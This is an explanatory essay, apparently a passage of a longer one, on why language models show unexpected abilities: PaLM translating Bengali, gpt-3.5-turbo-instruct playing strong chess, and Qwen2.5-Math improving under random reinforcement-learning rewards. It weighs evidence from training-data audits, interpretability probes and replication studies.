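PaLM's training data came to 780 billion tokens. About 5% of that was computer code, which leaves 741 billion tokens of ordinary language, and 0.026% of that is about 193 million. This nearly matches the datasheet's figure, so the percentage probably leaves out the code. Because 0.026% sounds so small, it may have made it easier to believe that the model had not been trained on the language.

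If each Bengali word takes four tokens, which is a cautious guess, PaLM trained on about 48 million words of Bengali, the equivalent of 480 novels of 100,000 words each. A person reading 200 words a minute for four hours a day would need nearly three years to finish them. In a collection a thousand times smaller, the same percentage of Bengali would amount to half a novel. Percentages are therefore a poor guide to whether a model could have learned something from its data.

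Bengali was also one of many non-English languages in PaLM's training data. *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024), a survey, gives the total as 124 languages and the non-English share as about 22%.

### Foreign text in "English" training data

Several groups had also reported that models that really were meant to be English-only did surprisingly well in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, checked the training text for other languages. They ran an automatic language identifier over every line of five common English collections and the first 50 million documents of a sixth, C4. They counted a line as non-English if the identifier classified it that way with enough confidence.

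All six collections contained non-English text, from about 300,000 tokens in a collection of books to an estimated 406 million in C4, whose makers had already filtered it to remove other languages. The training data of RoBERTa, one of the best-known "English" models, was 0.78% non-English, or about 222 million tokens. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 of the lines flagged as non-English from each collection. Most contained another language, but in one collection of stories about a quarter were plain English, often fragments of dialogue, so the counts are estimates.

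They then tested the models in about 50 languages. In one test, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values labelled each word's part of speech. T5, another English model, beat a deliberately multilingual one in German and Portuguese. Across all the tests, RoBERTa did better in languages that were more common in its training data (rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.69, ignoring sign). Its performance was less strongly correlated with a language's similarity to English (0.26 to 0.35).

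For BERT and T5, the link with the amount of data was weaker, probably because their tokenisers could not represent many foreign characters. T5's tokeniser replaced about 40% of the tokens in Arabic, Greek and Hebrew text with a placeholder. The successes were also uneven. On Arabic, RoBERTa labelled 79% of words correctly, whereas giving each word its most frequent label would have got 90% right.

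These correlations don't prove that the stray text caused the ability, since languages that are common on the Web may have other advantages. The obvious control is to train the same model again on pure English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not do this and consider it nearly impossible, because the only practical filters are language identifiers that make the same kind of mistakes.

### Accidental translations in PaLM's data

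A month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, published a search of PaLM's actual training text for what they call incidental bilingualism, meaning text in two languages that nobody put there to teach translation. Two of the three worked at Google. They looked for English alongside each of 44 other languages:

1. They split the training data into documents, or fragments of documents, of up to 2,048 tokens.
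2. A program tagged the language of each token. A document counted as bilingual if it had a long enough run of English and a run of another language.
3. They cut the bilingual documents into sentences and used another model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, whatever its language. Two sentences with sufficiently similar numbers counted as a translation pair.

About 1.4% of the documents were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translation pair. Some were scientific abstracts printed in both English and French. Briakou and colleagues report over 30 million pairs in total, although their figures for individual languages add up to about 28 million. To check the pairs' quality, they trained an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of the French ones. It did almost as well as a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection,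 scoring 37.3 against 38.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

They found 43,046 Bengali-English pairs. Their tools may be less accurate for Bengali than for French, but nearly every pair would have to be a mistake for Pichai's statement to be true.

The same work offers an explanation for what surprised Manyika. When Briakou and colleagues asked the full PaLM to translate from English into Bengali, labelling the text with the English names of the languages, a third of its answers were not in Bengali. The average quality was 27.8 on chrF, another 100-point measure of overlap. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the average to 47.2. Writing each language's name in that language, with no examples, raised it to 43.5, and nearly all the answers were then in Bengali. Most of the improvement therefore came from making clear which language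 to write. Five examples are too few to teach Bengali vocabulary, so the model already had the ability and the prompt elicited it.

### Training again without the translations

Finding translations in the data does not show that the model needed them, so Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on about 105 billion tokens each. They first replaced the translations with other bilingual text, then replaced all bilingual text with text in a single foreign language, and finally replaced all foreign text with English. The table gives the average BLEU score for translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

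| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the training text, yet without them the smaller model lost more than half its score, which is strong evidence that it had learned to translate largely from them. The larger model lost less than two points, or three when it had five examples to follow. The paper reports no repeat runs, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

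Nobody knows what the loss would be for the full PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. The experiment also provides no evidence about Bengali, because even with the full mixture the 8-billion-parameter model could barely translate the less common languages, averaging 2.6 on them.

The English-only score of 17.3 looks like the real anomaly, a model that translates from languages it never saw. But the filters missed some foreign text, as Blevins and Zettlemoyer would have predicted. The model also did well mainly with languages in the Latin alphabet, which share many words with English. It scored 23.1 from French and 0.6 from Arabic. (With five examples the English-only model seems to do even better, but those scores are identical to the ones in the row above for every language, which suggests a copying error.)

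### What the amount of data does not explain

If translation pairs matter less as models grow, larger models must be getting their ability to translate from something else as well. The full PaLM's scores also suggest this. Briakou and colleagues tested it on the same sentences in every language, using prompts with five examples, so its scores for translation into English are roughly comparable across languages.

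| Language | Documents in that language alone | Translation pairs with English | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 110 million | 6.6 million | 47.2 |
| Bengali | 827,000 | 43,000 | 35.4 |
| Kyrgyz | 872,000 | 37,000 | 25.2 |
| Gujarati | 147,000 | 5,300 | 37.5 |

PaLM had about 150 times as many translation pairs for French as for Bengali, but its Bengali score was only a quarter lower. Gujarati had an eighth as many pairs as Bengali and a seventh as many as Kyrgyz, yet it scored slightly higher than Bengali and far higher than Kyrgyz. The test sentences came from English Wikipedia, which was also in the training data, so memorisation may have raised all four scores, but it is unlikely to have favoured Gujarati. Gujarati probably did well partly because it is closely related to Hindi and several other languages in the training data, while Kyrgyz belongs to a different family.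 M. Alex O. Vasilescu of MIT allowed for this when criticising the broadcast, saying that a model could respond in Bengali only if its data contained Bengali or an overlapping language such as Assamese or Hindi.

Translation does not strictly require translated text. In 2017 Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues made word-for-word dictionaries from separate collections of text in two languages. They mapped the words of each language according to which words appear near them, then rotated one map until it fitted the other. This works because "dog" is related to "cat" and "bark" in much the same way as the French "chien" is to "chat" and "aboyer". Something similar could happen in a language model. If it represents a Bengali sentence and its English equivalent in nearly the same way internally, it can use what it learns from English text when processing Bengali. Translation then takes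 two skills, turning words into the shared representation and turning that representation back into words, and the model can learn both from text in each language separately. A few thousand translations that happen to be in the training data might be enough to align the representations of the two languages.

Interpretability researchers have since found such representations in other models. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025) took a model's internal values while it was translating one word and inserted them while it was translating another. They could change the concept without changing the output language, and vice versa. When they averaged the values for one concept over several languages, the model translated it better, which would be odd if each language had a separate representation.

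Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same internal features (patterns of activity that represent a concept) were active for smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, and other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in the right language. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This is consistent with Briakou's finding that larger models depend less on translations, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend.

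These interventions show that the shared representations are partly responsible for the model's output, at least for single words in widely used languages. They do not show how the representations formed during training, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on PaLM's Bengali. A direct test of the transfer would be to train a model without Hindi and the other languages related to Gujarati, then measure how much worse its Gujarati becomes.

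## A text model that played good chess

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model built to continue a user's text. Within days, people found that it played chess about as well as a skilled amateur. GPT-4, a more capable model in most respects, often made illegal moves when people played it through a chat window, and a year later most newer chat models still played badly. Google had published a table that showed whether PaLM was trained on Bengali, but OpenAI has never said how much chess gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct saw in training. Nobody outside the company can examine the model's parameters either, so explanations rely on the model's behavior and on experiments with other models.

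### Playing from a list of moves

Nicholas Carlini's *Playing chess with large language models* (2023) describes some of the first careful tests. Carlini gave the model the record of a game in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the standard text format for chess. A record starts with details such as the players' names and ratings, then lists the moves, for example "1. e4 e5". The model continued the text, and Carlini's program took the continuation as the next move. Like a person playing blindfold, the model could not see the board.

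Carlini connected the model to Lichess, a free chess website, where it made at least a few thousand moves, all of them legal. This is hard because a move can be illegal if it exposes the king to attack from a distant piece. Memorised games can't explain the model's play, because it still played well when Carlini himself played it in a few dozen games that reached positions never seen online.

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. A player rated R can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^((S − R)/400)) points per game against an opponent rated S, so a player rated 400 above an opponent can expect about 0.91 points per game. In *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated the model's rating at about 1750 after hundreds of games against chess programs. He also found illegal moves in 16% of games, so Carlini's record of no illegal moves does not hold under all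 conditions.

Carlini then tested the model on several thousand Lichess puzzles, in which the solver must find every move of the solution. It solved one rated 2600 but failed some trivial ones, including one where it only had to push a pawn. He had given the model the moves of the real game that led to each position. When he replaced them with a legal but absurd sequence that ended in the same position, the model did half as well.

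Carlini offered two explanations for the drop. The model might treat the strange moves as a sign of weak players and continue with weak moves, or it might lose track of the board. Another of his experiments fits the first explanation. He gave the model a game in which White brings out the king on the second move, a terrible move that people play as a joke, and the model made the same move for Black. He concluded that the model was continuing the text in a likely way rather than trying to win.

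### Thirteen models against Stockfish

In November 2024 a pseudonymous blogger, Dynomight, had 13 language models play Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, at its lowest setting. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models*, every model got the same prompt to act as a grandmaster and choose the next move in standard notation. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won all its games, but it played only ten. The other models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, played terribly.

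The test doesn't show much about how often the models would choose illegal moves, because Dynomight kept those moves out of the games. Dynomight restricted the open models to legal moves. OpenAI's models did not allow that restriction, so Dynomight gave them up to ten attempts at each move and picked a legal move at random if all ten failed. A Hackaday reader objected that this was not a fair measure of playing strength. The method does help models that lose track of the board, but those were mostly the models that lost, so removing that help would probably have widened the gap.

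A more serious objection appears in the comments on a LessWrong linkpost, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*. Some of the open models were base models, which are pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Dynomight gave them an instruction when a plain list of moves would have suited them better, so their poor results may understate their ability.

### Four explanations

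Many readers suspected a hidden chess engine, a program built to find good moves, but the behaviour of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct contradicts this theory. An engine chooses its move from the current position, so it should play equally well however the position arose, and it should never make an illegal move or copy a joke opening. The model met none of these expectations. Carlini's absurd game histories are the best evidence, because they changed only the moves leading to the position. The commenter swiftcoder, in crescit_eundo's Hacker News thread *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, suggested that OpenAI had decided chess was a benchmark worth winning, added a special case for it, and left it out of later models once the press lost interest. This would explain why only one model played well. Dynomight replied to the engine theory that several OpenAI employees had denied using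 one, and that a company that wanted to cheat would have little reason to stop at amateur strength.

Another commenter, derefr, proposed a version of the idea that avoids these objections. The model might pass the game to a second language model trained mostly on chess, or switch on an add-on with extra chess training. Such a system would still respond to the history of the game and the wording of the prompt. No outside test can exclude this, but there is no evidence for it. It would also leave much of the puzzle unsolved, since a language model would still be playing chess from a list of moves.

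Perhaps OpenAI trained its models on more chess. If so, its other models should also play well with the right prompt, while models from other companies should play badly until someone trains them on chess. Further training does have a large effect. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on chess games and reported a rating of 1788, although they let it sample up to ten times per move.

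GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, all between players rated 1800 or higher, according to an appendix to OpenAI's December 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, quoted in Simon Willison's *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (2024). A model that imitates such players well should play at a similar level, which is close to what people measured for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. But the quoted passage is about GPT-4 and does not give the number of games. OpenAI's page about the other model, *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct*, lists no training data. A Hackaday commenter said that OpenAI had trained this model on millions of games but could not find a source.

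The disclosure also shows that training on chess data is not enough to make a model play well. GPT-4 was trained on such data, yet the LessWrong post reports that many of its losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, in games run by Adam Karvonen, came from illegal moves.

The evidence is mixed on whether chat training, the fine-tuning that turns a model into a conversational assistant, destroys the ability to play chess. If it does, base models should play well and their chat versions badly. OpenAI's models roughly fit this pattern, but in Dynomight's test the open base models were not much better than their chat versions. Also, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well despite having been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so that kind of training doesn't necessarily ruin a model's chess.

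The ability may instead survive chat training but fail to appear in a conversation. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a LessWrong post, compares ways of playing against ChatGPT-3.5. When the user sent the full game record with each move, the model played legally for about 30 moves. In an ordinary conversation, by move 14 it could no longer find a legal move. The parameters were the same in both cases, so chat training cannot have erased everything the model learned about the rules. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4.

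Differences in architecture are the least promising explanation. If they were the cause, some transformer designs would remain poor at chess even with plenty of chess training. Dynomight's weak models included several from the Llama family, but *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama model trained on chess reached an estimated rating of 2630, stronger than most human grandmasters. A model that could attend to its whole input in both directions did only slightly better, at 2680. An ordinary language-model architecture can therefore support far better chess than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played.

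### Changing the prompt

A week after the first test, Dynomight tried to get better chess out of GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered only as a chat model. According to Willison, two changes to the prompt helped most. The first added just three examples, each a list of moves followed by a valid reply. The second, which Dynomight called regurgitation, had the model repeat every move of the game before giving its own. With both changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

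Dynomight also fine-tuned the model on chess positions, which improved its play too but did not seem to add much to the effect of the examples. Experimenters who fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo found that the way they presented the game still mattered afterwards. A critic replied that they might have used too little data for the model to learn an unfamiliar format.

Three examples cannot teach anyone to play chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability, and the earlier test had failed to elicit it. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, its poor performance was not evidence that it lacked competence. Dynomight combined two of the earlier explanations, concluding that OpenAI's models learn from more or better chess games than open models do, and that the resulting ability is hard to elicit from the chat versions.

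This is only a partial explanation, as Dynomight acknowledged. Nobody outside OpenAI could run GPT-4o as a plain text-completion model, so the experiments could not show whether the cause was the chat format or the training that goes with it. It is also unclear why regurgitation works, since writing out the moves both recreates the kind of text the model was pretrained on and gives it more computation before it chooses a move. Having the model repeat an equally long but irrelevant text would help separate these effects. The claim that OpenAI used better chess data than its competitors is inferred from how the models play.

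### Boards inside smaller models

Carlini thought the model must somehow maintain a representation of the board. Nobody can check this in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but researchers have found such representations in much smaller models trained only on games.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and turning over any enemy discs they trap. The training games consisted of random legal moves, and the text gave only the square of each move, without describing the board or the rules. The trained network, Othello-GPT, chose an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. To test for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network still made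 almost no illegal moves in games with the missing opening.

The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate networks that read a property from a model's internal values. The probes could tell whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc, with an error rate of 1.7%. To find out whether the model used this information, Li's group also intervened:

1. They stopped Othello-GPT partway through its computation and changed its internal values until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour.
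2. They let the computation continue from the changed values.
3. They compared the moves it predicted with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

The intervention reduced the average number of prediction errors per position, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce. Othello-GPT therefore used its internal representation of the board to choose moves and did not simply look up familiar sequences.

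Adam Karvonen extended the method to chess in 2024. His models, the larger of which had 50 million parameters, learned to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. A probe identified the contents of about 99% of squares. Karvonen then edited a model's internal representation of the board to erase the piece it was about to move. About 92% of its moves after the edit were legal on a board without that piece, compared with about 41% when he made no edit.

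Karvonen also found internal values that tracked the players' skill. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger model's win rate against the weakest Stockfish fell from about 70% to 17%. Karvonen raised the internal signal for skill, and the win rate recovered to 43%. In this model, much of the damage came from imitating weak players. The rest may come from tracking the board inaccurately, so both of Carlini's explanations for the effect of absurd game histories could be right.

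These models also depend on superficial features of their training text. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* estimates the rating of a Karvonen model at 2000 when it plays White but only 1301 overall, because a strong engine always played White in its training games. The blogger Prince describes a similar weakness in an eight-layer model of the same kind. Chess notation marks a check, an attack on the king, with a plus sign. When researchers removed the sign from positions in which the king was in check, the model had nearly a 40% chance of predicting an illegal move. It had apparently learned to recognise many checks by the plus sign instead of working out which pieces attacked the king.

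Othello-GPT and Karvonen's models show that a transformer can learn a working representation of the board just by being trained to continue lists of moves, which removes the main reason for suspecting a hidden engine. However, these models are far smaller than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and were trained only on games, so they cannot show what happens inside it.

### Language models at chess in 2025 and 2026

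Later models have mostly improved in a different way. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, so these models can compare several moves before choosing one. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, tested 15 reasoning models and 29 others against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average and the others 0.7%. Most of the failures had little to do with strategy, since the models without reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by not following the instructions for making a move. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, usually because it could not deliver checkmate before the game reached its move limit.

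OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, won every game against the random player at its medium setting. At its low setting it also played a chess engine, and Kolasani and colleagues estimated its rating at 758, about a thousand points below the rating that Acher had given gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The models in *LLM CHESS* could ask for a diagram of the board and a list of legal moves, but they never received the record of the game, the one format in which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had done well. The lower rating therefore does not show that chess ability had collapsed in two years. Kolasani and colleagues also found that scores varied widely with the format of the prompt and conversation.

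Puzzle results also suggest that reasoning helps models play chess. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved between 68% and 100% of the puzzles on each of 14 tactical themes, while the chat version, gpt-5-chat, solved between 28% and 68%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly as well as GPT-5, so Willison's 2024 remark that only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for chess is out of date.

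By October 2026 the best general-purpose models had probably overtaken gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. By contrast, *ChessBench* (2026), a summary dated July, reports that frontier models play at novice level, and that Claude Opus's rate of legal moves rose from 8% to 73% when the prompt listed the legal moves. The summary names the chatbot Claude as its author, so it needs independent confirmation. The results may differ mainly because of the test conditions, since even a strong player will lose by making an illegal move if the test counts that as a defeat.

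Bhaskar and colleagues also built a system similar to what believers in a hidden engine had imagined. Their model, QUEEN, connects a small language model to the internal layers of a chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level. After seven rounds of training, it reached an estimated rating of 2697, but an early version recommended illegal moves even though it was connected to the chess network. The illegal moves of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are therefore evidence against the model simply repeating an engine's move, but not against every possible connection to a chess program.

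## Mathematics scores that rose under random rewards

OpenAI's secrecy limited what outsiders could learn about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but gains in open models can also be hard to explain. In 2025, researchers found that a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored far higher on a standard test after training that rewarded its answers at random. Anyone can download this model, retrain it and examine its parameters, but the several groups that have done so still disagree about where the gain came from.

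### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Most of the experiments in this dispute use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

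1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, for example 16.
2. The checker gives each answer its reward, r.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards, within the group.
4. It changes the parameters to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

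If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training reinforces whatever the correct answers have in common.

With random rewards, right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero, so the model is usually expected to learn nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty reward programs, expresses this expectation as J = 0, where J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers rejected). A perfect checker has J = 1, while a coin toss has J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

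### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, under five kinds of reward. They tested it on MATH-500, which has 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward | Which answers earned it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
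| Correct | Those that matched the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority | Those that matched the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each answer with a chance of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with something in the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 |

On a 500-question test, chance variation in the score accounts for only two or three points. Randomly rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers, instead of half, also eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points, while rewarding none left it unchanged.

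The effect varied between model families. Qwen2.5-7B, a related general-purpose model, clearly improved with all the rewards except the random one. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Meta's Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse when the reward carried no information about correctness.

The gains were also smaller on new questions. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after the models' training data ended, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year's set has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is less than one and a half questions.

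These results cast doubt on other RLVR research, which had come to rely mostly on Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods that use very little correct information, one of which trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others. A new method that adds 20 points to Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500 may therefore be no better than random rewards.

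### The case for code-style reasoning

Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it had no means of running the code. It wrote out a program, predicted the output and used that to answer the question. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. (One of their tables gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.)

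Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%, and accuracy rose with it. This was only a correlation, since the model might have been using code mainly on easier questions. The researchers therefore induced code without any training, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The score rose by 15.0 points, to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4, which suggests that only the mathematics models had learned to use code well.

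Shao and colleagues also tried to block the strategy by withholding the reward from any answer that contained the word "python". Format rewards then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the explanation predicts. But incorrect rewards raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so training must have brought out something besides code. They suggest that the model also learned to repeat itself less. They add that many of the incorrect labels were close to the right answer, and that the model could earn a reward only by stating an answer the checker could read.

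### How clipping can favour existing habits

None of this explains how a random signal could push a model towards code or anything else. Shao and colleagues traced the push to clipping, a safety rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move the model. Let R be a token's new probability divided by its probability at the start of the round. With the usual setting, the rule takes effect when R leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2:

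1. Inside the range, rewards push the token's probability up or down. If the rewards are random, the pushes cancel on average.
2. Above 1.2, the rule switches off the upward pushes but not the downward ones, so the average push is down.
3. Below 0.8, it switches off the downward pushes, so the average push is up.

The rule therefore pulls every token back towards its old probability, but it treats common and rare tokens differently. It pushes a token that starts at 0.02 down once its probability passes 0.024. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02, which is impossible, so the rule can only push it up. Over many rounds, the model should become more likely to do what it already tended to do. For Qwen2.5-Math that includes writing code, which helps. The same drift would not help a model with unhelpful tendencies.

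To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and the reliable gain under random rewards disappeared. But two of the three ways changed the batch sizes so that the model received only an eighth as many parameter updates, which might itself explain the lack of progress. The third deleted the clipping rule, after which training became erratic and some runs still reached high scores.

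The first version of the paper, from June 2025, presented clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues made clipping the main explanation and said that such gains do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

### The case for memorised answers

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed that the training helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised. To look for contamination, they gave models only the first part of each test question and asked them to continue. A model that has never seen the question may guess a common phrase, but it should rarely reproduce the rest word for word.

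Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also showed signs of recall. In one case, it was given only the opening words of a question about perfect powers, supplied the missing number, 2²⁴, and solved the problem.

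| Test | Exact completions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 60% of the question |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% |
| AMC (an American school competition) | 42.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (version of May 2025) | 0% |

The test's two controls, another model and newer questions, leave little doubt that Qwen's training text contained many MATH-500 problems. A failure to complete a question is less conclusive, since a model could have learned a solution without being able to recite the question. The test also cannot show that recall produced the gain under random rewards. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not do by reciting stored answers.

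To address the gain itself, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems nobody can have seen, and trained the model on those. Each problem combines whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes in a chosen number of steps. The answers have many decimal places, so an exact match would almost never occur. They therefore gave partial credit according to the distance between the model's answer, a, and the true answer, b:

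reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

(The original formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) If the true answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 receives a reward of about 0.75 and an answer of 150 receives 0.25.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on five-step and ten-step problems, and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most a marginal gain, which faded on the longer problems. Performance collapsed when only wrong answers earned the reward.

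Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. But besides being new, their long sums involve less choice of method than competition problems, so a model that improves by switching to a better method would also gain little on them. The partial credit changed the training signal as well. The experiment shows that random rewards do not improve mathematics in general, but Shao's group had not claimed that they do.

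Both groups think that random rewards amplify something the model already had, but they disagree about whether it was a method or memorised answers. Wu and colleagues also use clipping in their explanation, and argue that it strengthens memorised answers because the model already gives their tokens a high probability. On the ten-step sums, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, which can be pushed back in either direction, so little changes.

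### A baseline that was too low

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Chat models are trained with a template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's text from the model's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that had never learned to use one. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official template substantially lowered its MATH-500 score. They report that much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the score it could reach without the template. Chat formatting similarly hid some models' ability to play chess.

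Shao's group found something similar. Their web page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a prompt unrelated to mathematics that raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. If this means percentage points, as it does elsewhere in their work, the untrained model could score 68.8% with that prompt, which makes the comparison between rewards look very different.

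| Baseline | Gain from correct rewards | Gain from random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, 49.4% | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| Irrelevant prompt, 68.8% | 9.7 | 2.0 |

The second row is only a rough guide, because a fair comparison would also search for the best prompt for each trained model. Still, it suggests that random rewards may seem nearly as good as correct ones mostly because of the default prompt. Both kinds of training overcome the model's initial weakness with that prompt, and correct rewards then produce a further gain.

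The method used to extract a model's final answer can also distort a baseline. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that this method can change MATH scores by up to 10 points. If a base model often puts its answer in the wrong place, any training that teaches it the right place will look like progress in mathematics.

A low baseline does not explain everything. Wu and colleagues observed that random and incorrect rewards continued to help the Qwen base model but eventually harmed Llama, so they looked for a further cause.

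### The challenge of December 2025

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both clipping and contamination as explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards several times with clipping and several times without. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, nearly the opposite of what Shao's group had reported. Clipping made the model's outputs less varied, and removing it made them more varied, but scores could rise in either case.

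They also argue mathematically that clipping is too weak to matter. In their runs it affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because under random rewards the ordinary signal points in a different direction each time and largely cancels, whereas a bias accumulates. In a simplified example, random pushes of size 17 add up to about 17√n after n updates, and steady pushes of size 1 add up to n. The two totals are equal after 17², or 289, updates. Shao's runs made eight updates per step for 300 steps, or 2,400 in all. The repeated runs are therefore better evidence against the clipping explanation than the calculation is.

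Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in two models outside the Qwen-Math series, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which counts against contamination as the explanation. In one run without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. It made a comparable gain with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller and possibly contaminated model, did not make similar gains.

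Neither of the two successes is a clean counterexample. QwQ comes from the same team as Qwen. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on the written reasoning of its own model, R1. Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama and R1 show contamination on MATH-500. Their result shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen-Math, but not that it occurs in a model that has never seen the test.

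The starting score of 65.6% is also suspicious, because DeepSeek had reported 89.1% for the same model on MATH-500. DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues trained the model with a limit of 8,192. A model that has learned to reason at length may reach that limit before it states an answer. Training could then raise the score by shortening answers, without improving the model's mathematics. A record of how many answers were cut off before and after training would settle this.

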